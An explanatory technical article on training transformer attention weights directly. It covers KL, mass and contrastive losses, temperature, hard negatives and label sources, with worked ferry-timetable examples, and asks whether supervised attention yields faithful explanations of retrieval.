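# Training attention weights directly: does it make a model's retrieval more transparent and controllable?

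## What are attention weights, and what does it mean to train them directly?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on its context, which consists of the question, any documents that came with it, and the answer so far. An operation called attention gathers information from this context. It gives each position a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, which determines what share that position contributes. Developers usually train the model to produce the right text and let that training determine the weights, rather than setting them directly.

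Attention supervision instead trains the weights directly. Researchers label the part of the context that holds the answer and add a training penalty that grows as more of the attention weight falls elsewhere. They hope the model will find the right passage more reliably and that its weights will show which passage it used. Whether the method achieves either goal depends on how much of the model's behaviour is determined by its attention weights.

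### Inside one attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and attention heads move information between these vectors. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The head uses queries and keys only for matching, and the content it moves comes from the values.

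To compute the weights for the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with each key $k_j$, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, to get a score:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division matters for training the weights. If the numbers in $q$ and $k_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Keys in the 2017 model had 64 numbers, so undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Training can hardly change the weights when those gradients are close to zero.

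The softmax turns scores into attention weights $a_j$, and the head's output $o$ is the sum of the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Suppose a traveller asks when the night ferry to Harwick leaves, and the context holds four entries, each short enough to treat as a single position. One head might score them like this:

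| Entry | Score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night ferry to Harwick leaves at 22:40. | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |
| The day ferry to Harwick leaves at 09:15. | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |
| The Harwick terminal has two cafés. | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |
| Bicycles travel free on weekdays. | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |

Suppose each value vector has two numbers, the first counting towards the answer "22:40" and the second towards "09:15". The night-ferry entry has the value (1, 0), the day-ferry entry has (0, 1), and the other two have (0, 0). The head's output is then (0.644, 0.237), which favours 22:40.

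The weights always add up to 1, so a larger weight on one entry leaves less for the others. Adding a hundred more irrelevant sentences, each with a score of −2, would lower the weight on the night ferry from 0.644 to 0.45. Adding a single near-copy of the right sentence instead, with a score of 3, would lower it to 0.39.

Real entries span many tokens. An entry's attention mass is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. If the night-ferry sentence splits into ten tokens whose weights add up to 0.644, its attention mass is 0.644. Longer entries tend to have more mass, even when no single token stands out. For example, a passage of 200 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each has a mass of 0.2.

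### Many heads and a running state

A model contains many such heads. The 2017 transformer had eight in each attention layer, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about a thousand in total. Each head has its own matrices and so computes its own attention weights. A model's "attention" on a passage therefore always means the attention of some chosen heads, or an average over them. A few heads, called retrieval heads, measurably attend to the relevant part of the context.

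Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the heads fit together. Each position has a running state, which they call the residual stream. Each head multiplies its output by one more matrix and adds the result to that state. Other layers, which work on one position at a time, also add their outputs. Whatever is in the state stays there unless a later layer removes it. A token's initial vector also has a direct path to the prediction of the next token that doesn't pass through any head. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which makes "Obama" likely even without the rest of the context.

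Their analysis also distinguishes which tokens a head reads from and what information it moves. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine which features of the attended token the head adds to the running state. A weight of 0.644 on a sentence therefore doesn't show which features the head moved. Some of the information may also have come from other tokens, if earlier layers moved it into the attended position.

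### Adding a loss on the weights

Training adjusts a model's matrices to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the output text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Ordinary training does shape attention weights, because it adjusts all the network's matrices, including the query and key matrices. But it raises the weight on an entry only to the extent that this makes the correct text more probable. If the model can already produce the text in another way, training does little to direct attention to any particular entry.

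*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) shows how loosely a model's output constrains its attention weights. The same eight-layer network was trained twice on the same data, changing only which output positions counted in the loss. The experiment measured attention sinks, the tendency of heads to put much of their weight on the first token whatever that token is. When every position counted, 31.6% of attention went to the first token, compared with 4.9% when only the answer counted. Recall was nearly the same despite the very different weights, at 32.0% and 33.3%.

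Attention supervision keeps the ordinary loss and adds another that is a function of the weights:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{attention}}$$

The simplest attention loss is the negative logarithm of the attention mass on the designated entry, which the training labels mark as correct. For the night ferry, the loss is −ln 0.644, or 0.44. If the mass rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.11, and at a mass of 1 it would be zero. The labels are used only in training, and afterwards the model receives an ordinary context without them.

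The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the attention loss relative to the task loss. *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (Gupta, You and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 to train a model to pick the relevant document from a list. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 for a model that answers questions about images. These values can't be compared across papers because each attention loss has its own scale, but too large a λ can hurt performance. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), where the target is a teacher's attention rather than a labelled entry, the average score fell from 34.02 at a λ of 0.5 to 32.85 at 1.0 and 31.82 at 2.0. The paper's explanation is that matching attention leaves the loss on the text with too little influence.

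Gupta and colleagues also tried training without the task loss. The model then named the right document in its text in 15.8% of cases, compared with 28.7% when trained with both losses. Picking the document with the most attention mass instead, which is called an attention readout, gave the right one in 28.6% of cases without the task loss and 29.1% with both losses, so a model can evidently attend to the right document and still name the wrong one.

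### Why researchers want to do this

One reason to train attention weights directly is to reduce distraction. *MuDAF* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains selected heads to favour the passages that answer a question, on the premise that irrelevant input draws attention away from the relevant part. Long inputs are a well-documented problem. *Context Rot*, a study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber for Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

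Attention supervision is a sensible remedy only if the trouble lies in competition for attention, and there is decent evidence that much of it does. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held the context at a fixed length and varied the proportion $p$ of hard distractors, passages on the right topic that lack the answer. From the softmax they derived the attention mass on the right passage as

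$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the combined pull of the distractors if all of them are weak, $b$ their pull if all are hard, and $c$ the pull of everything else. Since $b$ is far larger than $a$, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. Accuracy behaved in the same way. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 128,000 tokens of context and questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 58% of the total loss of accuracy came with the first tenth of hard distractors.

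*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured attention and accuracy on the same trials. The task was to recall a four-digit code assigned to a noun. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at or above 0.96. When statements in the same format as the correct one replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21, and statements that gave the same noun a different code caused most of the drop. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of the attention mass on the correct statement explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2 to 8%.

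This result comes from small models on one synthetic task, and it is only a correlation because Liu did not intervene on the weights. A model that cannot tell two statements apart will split its attention between them and also answer badly, so low attention mass could be a symptom, and forcing the weights would not necessarily teach the model the difference. Competing statements also don't explain every failure. In the same paper, padding with blank space, which adds no competing statements, cut one model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59.1% to 36.0%. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up, or offered unsure and wrong answers, long before their context windows were full. A loss on passage weights would probably not fix that.

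The other motive is transparency. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models", but Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed that ordinary attention weights explain much. Vargas, Valem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Topical Similarity*, accept that attention is not interpretable by nature and propose to make it so. They train a retriever, a model that selects passages for another model to use, so that its attention matches the words human annotators marked as evidence. Hu and colleagues add that a reward for correct answers is the same whether a model used the right part of an image, guessed, or relied on what such pictures usually show. A model that visibly attends to the right region seems easier to trust, but this needs testing.

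### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this area often promise faithfulness, but they use the word in two senses. One is context faithfulness, the degree to which the supplied context supports an answer and the answer follows that context. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test it by asking the same question twice, once with a context that contains the needed information and once with a minimally edited context that lacks it. A faithful model answers the first time and declines the second. Most of the 39 models they tested leaned towards answering regardless. Qwen3.6-27B, in its thinking mode, answered 57% of the questions whose context was insufficient and declined only 2% of those whose context was sufficient. Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the model had learned the fact in training, so accuracy alone does not show whether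 a model used its context.

Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the output really depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are most clearly dangerous when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a convincing but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

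Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not use human labels of the correct evidence, because these labels record what people think a model should have used. Attention supervision trains the weights to match such labels. If they match after training, the training has worked and the weights have become more plausible, but showing that they are faithful requires separate evidence, which is hard to get. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary with the task and the model.

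### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who reports that attention supervision "works" may be making any of three claims, and each calls for its own kind of test.

1. Placement: attention lands on the right entry. Measuring attention mass on examples outside the training set is enough to settle this.
2. Dependence: the output depends on that entry. This takes an intervention, such as deleting or altering the entry and seeing whether the answer changes.
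3. Explanation: a reader of the weights learns why the model answered as it did. Here the weights have to agree with what interventions reveal, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

In the ferry example, attention can be placed on the right entry without the answer depending on it. Suppose the model saw the Harwick timetable during its original training, and this memory has already added (2, 0) to the running state. The head adds (0.644, 0.237), and the total of (2.644, 0.237) gives the answer 22:40. If we delete the night-ferry sentence, the softmax redistributes the weight over the three remaining entries, the day ferry gets 0.665, and the total becomes (2, 0.665). The answer is still 22:40, so the night-ferry entry made no difference to it, and a reader who took that entry's weight of 0.644 as the reason for the answer would have been wrong.

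An answer can also depend on a sentence when the displayed weights don't explain why. For example, the displayed head may put most of its weight on the cafés while another head retrieves the departure time from the night-ferry sentence. Deleting that sentence would then change the answer, though the displayed weights would have given a reader no reason to expect it.

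## How does a loss move attention onto labelled entries?

Many attention losses compare a head's weights with a target distribution built from the labels. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) uses sentences in which one party feels positively or negatively about another, such as "I respect my collaborator". Annotators marked the words that reveal the feeling, here "respect". If they marked $m$ words in a sentence, the target $t$ gives each of those words a weight of $1/m$ and every other word zero.

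### Pulling the weights towards a target

To measure the mismatch, Zhong and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, a) = \sum_j t_j \ln \frac{t_j}{a_j} = -\ln m - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{labelled}} \ln a_j$$

With one labelled entry, $m$ is 1 and the loss is simply the negative logarithm of that entry's weight. The gradient on a score $s_j$, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises, is the weight minus the target:

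$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j - t_j$$

Suppose a head confuses the two ferries from the earlier example and gives only a tenth of its attention to the night ferry, the designated entry. The loss is then −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.

| Entry | Weight | Target | Gradient on the score | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night ferry | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.297 |
| Day ferry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.397 |
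| Cafés | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.197 |
| Bicycles | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.109 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so the night ferry's score rises and the day ferry's falls furthest, because it is the wrong entry with the most weight. Subtracting each gradient from its score once gives the weights in the last column and lowers the loss to 1.22. The bicycles gain a little weight although their score fell, because the day ferry's score fell by much more. The gradients reach zero only when the weights equal the target.

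In a real model, the scores are computed from query and key vectors, so training passes these gradients back to those vectors. The query moves towards the designated entry's key and away from the weighted average of all the keys. The head's own value and output matrices receive no gradient from this loss, because the attention weights don't depend on them. The loss therefore changes which entries the head attends to, but only the task loss can teach the model how to use their content.

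### Accepting any split among the labelled entries

The loss in the earlier ferry example, $-\ln M$, is a mass loss: it depends only on $M$, the attention mass on all the labelled entries together. Suppose the labels mark two entries and the head gives them 0.90 and 0.05. The mass loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, so there is little left to train. The KL loss is 0.86, because its target is 0.5 for each. The two losses differ by a single term:

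$$\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, a) = -\ln M + \mathrm{KL}\!\left(t \,\Big\|\, \frac{a}{M}\right)$$

where $a/M$ stands for the weights on the labelled entries, rescaled to add up to 1. The extra term, 0.81 here, is a penalty for dividing attention unevenly among them. It gives the stronger entry's score a gradient of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so training takes attention away from a correct entry. The mass loss raises both scores, but in proportion to the weight each entry already has, which widens the gap.

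An even split makes sense when the answer needs both entries, for example when one gives the ferry's departure time and the other the walking time to the terminal. If both entries state the same departure time, reading one is enough, so the mass loss fits better. A plain list of labelled entries doesn't show which case applies, so whoever picks the loss has to decide.

Hu and colleagues chose an even split for questions about images. Each marked region gets the same share of the target however large it is, so that big regions don't crowd out small ones. *Faithful-MR1* (2026), another method for image questions, uses a mass loss with a ceiling. It trains a special marker token, placed before the model's reasoning, to put a mass of 0.8 on the marked regions:

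$$L = -0.8 \ln M - 0.2 \ln(1 - M)$$

This loss is smallest when the labelled entries receive 0.8 of the attention, so training lowers their share if it rises above that and leaves a fifth for everything else.

### Other ways to measure the mismatch

Squared error is an alternative to KL, but it corrects a head only weakly when the head starts out wrong, because its gradient on a score contains the entry's own weight as a factor. In the ferry table, half the squared error would give the night ferry a gradient of −0.12 instead of −0.9, and an entry with a weight near zero would get almost no gradient. This may be why squared error did worst when Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, compared three losses for a Chinese-to-English translation system. Squared error scored 39.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A loss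 much like the mass loss scored 39.6, and cross-entropy, which has the same gradients as KL, scored 40.0. The differences are small and come from one development set.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless trained one attention head of BERT, an older transformer, with squared error. The target was 1 for every word that annotators had marked. Attention weights add up to 1, so they can't reach this target when several words are marked. After training, 94% of the words the head highlighted were marked ones, but it highlighted only 58% of all marked words. A loss that does little to raise the weights of neglected words would produce this pattern.

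In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) couldn't get supervision of the softmax weights to work in their recurrent networks. Instead, they passed each score through a sigmoid and applied the loss to the results. The sigmoid maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so several words can have values close to 1 at the same time.

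KL also depends on the order of its arguments. Hu and colleagues normally use KL(attention || target), which penalises attention where the target is close to zero more than it penalises too little attention on marked regions. It would be infinite if the head attended anywhere with a target of zero, so they mix a little uniform weight into the target. Their default scored 81.8 on average over three benchmarks, against 81.0 with the order reversed. The shape of the target mattered more, as replacing a smooth bump over each region with a hard-edged box cut the average to 79.3.

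### Long and redundant labels

If the target is uniform over tokens, the KL loss is lowest when a head attends equally to every token in the label, including the useless ones. Suppose a label covers the ten tokens of the night-ferry sentence. One head puts 0.91 of its attention on the departure time and 0.01 on each of the other nine tokens. Another puts 0.05 on each of the ten tokens and the other half of its attention outside the sentence. The KL loss is 1.85 for the first head and 0.69 for the second, so it favours the second head even though half of that head's attention is outside the label. The mass loss is zero for the first head and 0.69 for the second.

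Zhong and colleagues found this problem in their data. Annotators marked fewer than two words on average in one of their two collections and more than four in the other, where they marked phrases such as "rubbed their palms at length". When the marked phrase is "dissatisfaction over", half the target attention goes to "over". Zhong and colleagues suspect that such words explain why the trained weights on the collection with long labels looked sensible to people but didn't point to the words the classifier relied on.

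Examples with many marked words can also dominate training. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a method for detecting hate speech, adds up the negative log weights of all the marked words without dividing by their number, so an example with ten marked words has about ten times as much effect on the scores as an example with one.

Vargas and colleagues give filler less weight according to its part of speech. Nouns and verbs count 1.0, prepositions 0.3, articles 0.2 and punctuation 0. The target for "Dissatisfaction over" would then be split about 77% to 23% between the two words. Their formula has a different problem, because it puts the attention weights through a second softmax before comparing them with the target. In a text of 128 tokens, their maximum, a token that held all of the attention would end up with a share of only 0.02, so the loss can't get near zero however closely the original weights match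 the target.

### Where the labels come from

Human annotators are the most direct source of labels, but they often mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on marked words of 0.49 for an English hate-speech dataset and 0.62 for a Portuguese one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, which discards the disagreement. A graded target preserves it by giving more weight to words that more annotators marked. Neither target is clearly better at placing attention. Graded targets raised the match with the majority's words from 0.651 to 0.681 in English but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.655 in Portuguese.

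The instructions given to annotators also matter. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The dataset's instructions had led annotators to leave out words that both sentences share, though a model may need those words to compare the sentences. Supervision made the classifier less accurate on this dataset, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the instructions.

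Sometimes the evidence for a label lies outside the text. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked experts to mark the smallest set of words that made a tweet by gang-involved young people aggressive, leaving out fillers such as "on" and "lol". The experts marked no words in 55 of the 329 aggressive tweets because they had inferred the aggression from context, such as earlier posts or exchanges between users. A loss that forced attention onto some word in those tweets would teach the model a false reason for the label.

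Marking words is expensive, but even a few labels help considerably. In the sentiment experiments described above, training with 100 marked examples, 4 to 7% of those available, improved results by about 2.5 points, and using the full set improved them by 5 to 8.

For question answering over documents, the labelled entry is usually the passage that supports the answer. Suppose the question asks when a ferry departs, and a second passage also gives the time but has no label. Its target is zero, so the loss pushes attention away from correct evidence. Splitting a text into chunks can also mislabel passages. Vargas and colleagues treat any chunk that overlaps the annotated span as evidence, so a chunk with only the last few words of the relevant sentence counts.

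Attention mass favours long passages, but *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) points out that the average weight per token has the opposite fault, because it dilutes a strong signal in a long passage and overrates short irrelevant ones. The paper trains the model to write out only the supporting passage, on the expectation that attention will shift to it, and puts no loss on the attention weights themselves.

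For images, the labels are boxes around the relevant regions, and other models often draw them. Hu and colleagues tested how accurate the boxes need to be. Shifting them slightly in half of the training examples lowered the average by 0.6 points, while placing them at random lowered it to 76.2, below the 79.6 from the same training without any attention loss. Hu and colleagues apply the loss only to answers that an automatic checker accepts. Without this filter the average was 78.4, because even good boxes did harm when the model's own answer was wrong. The loss also measures only how attention is divided within the image. A region with 90% of the attention on the image has a weight of only 0.018 if the whole image receives 0.02.

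Gemini 3 Flash was given both the question and the correct answer when it produced the boxes for *Faithful-MR1*. A labeller that knows the answer may mark regions that confirm it, which aren't always those someone would need to look at to find it.

Labels made with hindsight can set a target that attention can't reach, as Liu and colleagues' translation system shows. Its labels came from a word aligner, a program that matches the words of a finished translation to those of the original. The aligner uses the translated word, but the attention head has to assign its weights before that word is generated. Supervision reduced the attention's error rate from 50.6% to 43.3%, still far above the aligner's 30.6%.

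A larger language model can also act as the teacher. A student that copies the teacher's attention weights copies everything in them, including any attention sink. In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead use what they call causal attention distillation. They pick problems that the teacher solves and the student doesn't, and measure how sensitive each model's loss is to each token of the problem. Tokens count as distractions if they affect the student's loss much more than the teacher's and both models answer correctly without them. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's output on both the full problem and a version with a distracting stretch removed.

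Neither part of this loss involves attention weights, and the sensitivities are gradients, so despite its name the method isn't attention supervision in the sense used here. It does seem to help. A 3-billion-parameter student averaged 51.9 on three maths benchmarks, compared with 50.3 after ordinary distillation. Cutting random tokens instead made results worse on two of three benchmarks. Guo and colleagues also report that removing the distractions raised accuracy on maths training problems by over 20% before any training, but this is at least partly because they chose tokens whose removal corrects the answer.

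### Earlier versions of the idea

Memory networks, which Jason Weston and colleagues introduced in 2014, stored sentences as separate records and learned which ones to look up by training on data with the supporting facts marked. A 2015 successor learned this from answers alone. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) removed every step after attention, so the probability of an answer is the total attention on the places where it occurs in the text. Ordinary training on answers then amounts to a mass loss, which, as *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) notes, drives attention onto the positions of candidate answers. This loss doesn't distinguish an occurrence that supports the answer from one that merely repeats the word.

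Researchers have trained classifiers on human rationales, the passages people mark as reasons for a label, since 2007. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) used a classifier that weights each sentence of a film review by its estimated probability of being a rationale. In the best of several runs, it classified 90% of 200 reviews correctly, compared with 88.5% for the best run of a version that learned its attention without rationales, a difference of three reviews.

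In these early systems, a single attention step fed the answer or the classifier, so moving the weights necessarily changed what the output was based on. In a transformer, a loss on one head can move that head's attention exactly as intended without changing what the rest of the network does.

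## What do contrastive losses, hard negatives and temperature add?

A contrastive loss compares the designated entry with the other entries in the context, instead of comparing each weight with a fixed target. It starts from one score $s$ per entry, and researchers can choose what that score measures. The usual version is InfoNCE, named after noise-contrastive estimation:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

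Here $s^+$ is the designated entry's score, and the sum runs over all entries, including the designated one. The temperature $T$ scales the differences between scores before exponentiation. The fraction is the designated entry's softmax share, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss is zero when that share is 1. If 30 entries all score the same, each has a share of 1/30 and the loss is 3.40.

The wrong entries in the sum are called negatives. A hard negative is one that resembles the designated entry, such as last winter's timetable for the same night ferry.

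If each entry is a single token, $s$ is its raw attention score, and $T = 1$, then InfoNCE is the negative logarithm of the attention weight, as in the earlier ferry example. Anything InfoNCE adds comes from a different score, a different temperature or a better choice of negatives.

### What counts as an entry's score

Gupta and colleagues use attention mass in BlockRank, their method for picking relevant documents from a list. Their prompt ends with a phrase that introduces the answer, and they take the attention from two of its tokens, a colon and an opening bracket, at one middle layer. They had noticed that such tokens attend mostly to the right document even after ordinary fine-tuning. For each token, they compute a softmax over the document tokens, leaving out the instructions and the question. They then add up both tokens' weights on each document, which gives it a score between 0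 and 2.

Because of this restricted softmax, the score measures only how attention is divided among the documents. A document can score well even when the model's heads put most of their attention on the instructions.

MuDAF, Liu and colleagues' method for answering questions over many passages, computes its contrastive loss from query and key vectors instead of attention weights. It scores each passage by the cosine similarity between the query vector of the question's last token and the average key vector of the passage's tokens. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues join the vectors of all the selected heads end to end and compute a single cosine, which they found more stable than a separate cosine for each head. With a single cosine, one head can still favour a wrong passage as long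 as the other heads outweigh it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, score documents with a router. MSA stands for Memory Sparse Attention, a design for models that search a very large store of documents. Alongside the ordinary query and key matrices, each head gets two extra matrices that produce routing queries and routing keys. The score takes several steps:

1. Split each document into chunks of 64 tokens and average the routing keys within each chunk.
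2. Compute the cosine between every question token's routing query and every chunk's routing key, and average it over the heads.
3. For each chunk, keep the highest value over the question tokens.
4. Give the document the score of its best chunk.

The model then applies ordinary attention to the 16 documents with the highest scores. The contrastive loss therefore trains which documents the model can attend to, but it doesn't directly train how the heads divide their attention among them. Because the routing matrices start out random, Chen and colleagues first give the contrastive loss ten times the weight of the text loss, and later reverse the ratio.

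### Why averaged keys can misrank attention mass

Liu and colleagues justify averaging a passage's keys as a way to approximate its attention mass. The dot product of a query with the average key equals the average of the raw attention scores on the passage's tokens. But attention mass depends on the exponentials of those scores, so the two measures can rank passages differently.

In a ten-token passage where the departure time has a score of 5 and the other nine tokens have 0, the average score is 0.5 and the exponentials add up to 157. In a second passage where all ten tokens have a score of 1, the average is 1 but the exponentials add up to only 27. A head would give the first passage almost six times as much attention mass as the second, but ranking by averaged keys would put the second one higher. So averages are least reliable when a single phrase holds the answer, which is common in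 question answering.

The average key vector also doesn't reflect passage length, whereas attention mass favours long passages. Cosine similarity discards the vector's norm, even though a key with a larger norm gives a larger dot product and so affects real attention.

The choice of score also changes which tokens the loss trains. A loss on the average pushes every key in the passage equally, including those of articles and punctuation, whereas a loss on attention mass mainly pushes the keys of tokens that already have some weight. The approximation still seems good enough to move real attention, since the heads that Liu and colleagues trained became more reliable at picking out the right passages, as measured by attention mass. MSA is less likely to dilute a strong phrase because it averages over only 64 tokens and then takes the best chunk.

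*VADIS* (Qiu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a tool that helps clinicians search medical papers, adds up the raw attention scores of a document's tokens without a softmax. The two passages above would score 5 and 10, so the second again ranks higher. A long document can also get a high total from many slightly relevant tokens.

### What temperature does

Temperature matters most when scores can vary only within a narrow range, as attention masses do. Suppose the context holds 30 documents about ferries, and one query token's attention mass is 0.30 on the designated document, 0.25 on last winter's timetable, and 0.45 in total on the other 28.

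| Document | Attention mass | Share at T = 0.05 | Share at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated document | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.043 |
| Hard negative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.041 |
| Each of the other 28 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.033 |

At BlockRank's temperature of 0.05, the loss is 0.38. At a temperature of 1, the shares are almost equal and the loss is 3.14. The loss can't fall much further, because attention mass can't exceed 1. Even if the designated document held all the attention, its share would be $e/(e+29)$, or 0.086, and the loss would still be 2.46. The second softmax of Vargas and colleagues has this problem. Cosine similarities have a milder form of it. With 30 entries and a temperature of 1, the loss stays above 1.59 even with the best possible cosines. The raw sums in VADIS have no upper limit, so Qiu and colleagues don't need a temperature.

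A small temperature also concentrates training on the closest competitors. For two negatives $j$ and $k$, the ratio of their shares is

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{(s_j - s_k)/T}$$

In the example, the hard negative's share is about 108 times that of an irrelevant document at a temperature of 0.05, but only 1.26 times at a temperature of 1. Training depends on how this affects the raw attention scores. If we treat each document as a single token, the hard negative's score receives 82% of the total downward push on wrong documents at a temperature of 0.05, and 36% at a temperature of 1. The plain mass loss, $-\ln M$, would also give it 36%. InfoNCE on attention masses at a temperature of 1 thus behaves much like the mass loss, except that in this example it pushes on the designated document less than a third as strongly.

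The concentration is a drawback if the head starts out badly wrong. Suppose the designated document has a mass of only 0.01 and the hard negative has 0.54. The gradient on the designated document's raw score is −0.99 with the mass loss, but only −0.31 with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.05. InfoNCE mostly lowers the hard negative's score, and even raises the scores of the 28 irrelevant documents a little. BlockRank largely avoids this situation by using tokens and a layer where attention already tends to land on the right document.

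A small temperature also lets the loss reach almost zero while much of the attention is still elsewhere. If the designated document's mass rises to 0.50 and the hard negative's falls to 0.05, InfoNCE at temperature 0.05 drops to about 0.002, while the mass loss is still 0.69. InfoNCE at this temperature trains the model to give the right document clearly more attention than the others, which is enough for an attention readout. Getting nearly all of the attention onto the evidence requires a different loss or a higher temperature.

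The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores. If an attention sink took 98% of the attention and the documents shared the other 2% in the same proportions as before, even a temperature of 0.05 would give every document a share between 0.033 and 0.037. BlockRank avoids this problem by applying the softmax over document tokens. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) trains models to find relevant pages in documents given as images, and rescales the attention scores within each example for the same reason. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) adds up the attention of selected heads, and reports that the range of the resulting scores is unstable because instruction tokens, including attention sinks, affect them.

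One fixed temperature may not suit every question either. In *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that lowering the temperature while holding the scores fixed concentrates the push on the higher-scoring negatives, unless all the negatives score the same. They set a temperature for each training example, lowering it when the right passage barely beats its strongest competitor or loses to it. On a benchmark of passages that are hard to understand outside their documents, this raised ranking quality from 76.1 to 77.6 out of 100. Their scores are cosines between question and passage vectors, so the gain may not carry over to attention weights.

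### Choosing negatives

A small temperature concentrates training on the hardest negatives, which doesn't help if even those are too easy. Suppose we replace last winter's timetable in the example with an irrelevant document that attracts as little attention as the other 28. The designated document's mass rises to 0.39 because it has less competition, and the loss falls from 0.38 to 0.017. The model then has almost nothing left to learn from this example, although it may still be unable to tell this winter's timetable from last winter's. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) makes the same point about retrievers in general, that easy negatives give weak signals while hard ones force finer distinctions.

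Qiu and colleagues trained VADIS with random negatives, pairing each question with its own passage and 15 passages drawn from other questions. The model ranked the right passage in its top ten for 70.1% of questions about clinical notes, compared with 68.4% for the next best system they tested. Random negatives can therefore teach a model to match questions with passages on the same topic. Qiu and colleagues didn't train a version with hard negatives, so their results don't show how much more accurate that would have made the model.

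Other evidence suggests that the harm could be considerable. Wang and colleagues examined a retriever already trained on negatives from the same document. It failed to rank the right passage first for 6,976 of 19,974 questions, and in 82% of these failures another passage from the same document scored higher. One question asked how many goals the footballer Gonçalo Ramos scored in the 2019–20 UEFA Youth League. The retriever ranked a passage about his goals in 2022–23 above the right one. Both passages cover the same player's scoring record in European competitions, so only the season distinguishes them.

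Researchers find such passages in several ways:

- Gupta and colleagues use a smaller retriever to fetch 30 passages for each question, and make sure that the right one is among them.
- *LLM2IR* (2026) uses BM25, a standard formula for word overlap, to find documents similar to the one it is training on.
- Liu and colleagues add passages from Wikipedia pages that link to one another.
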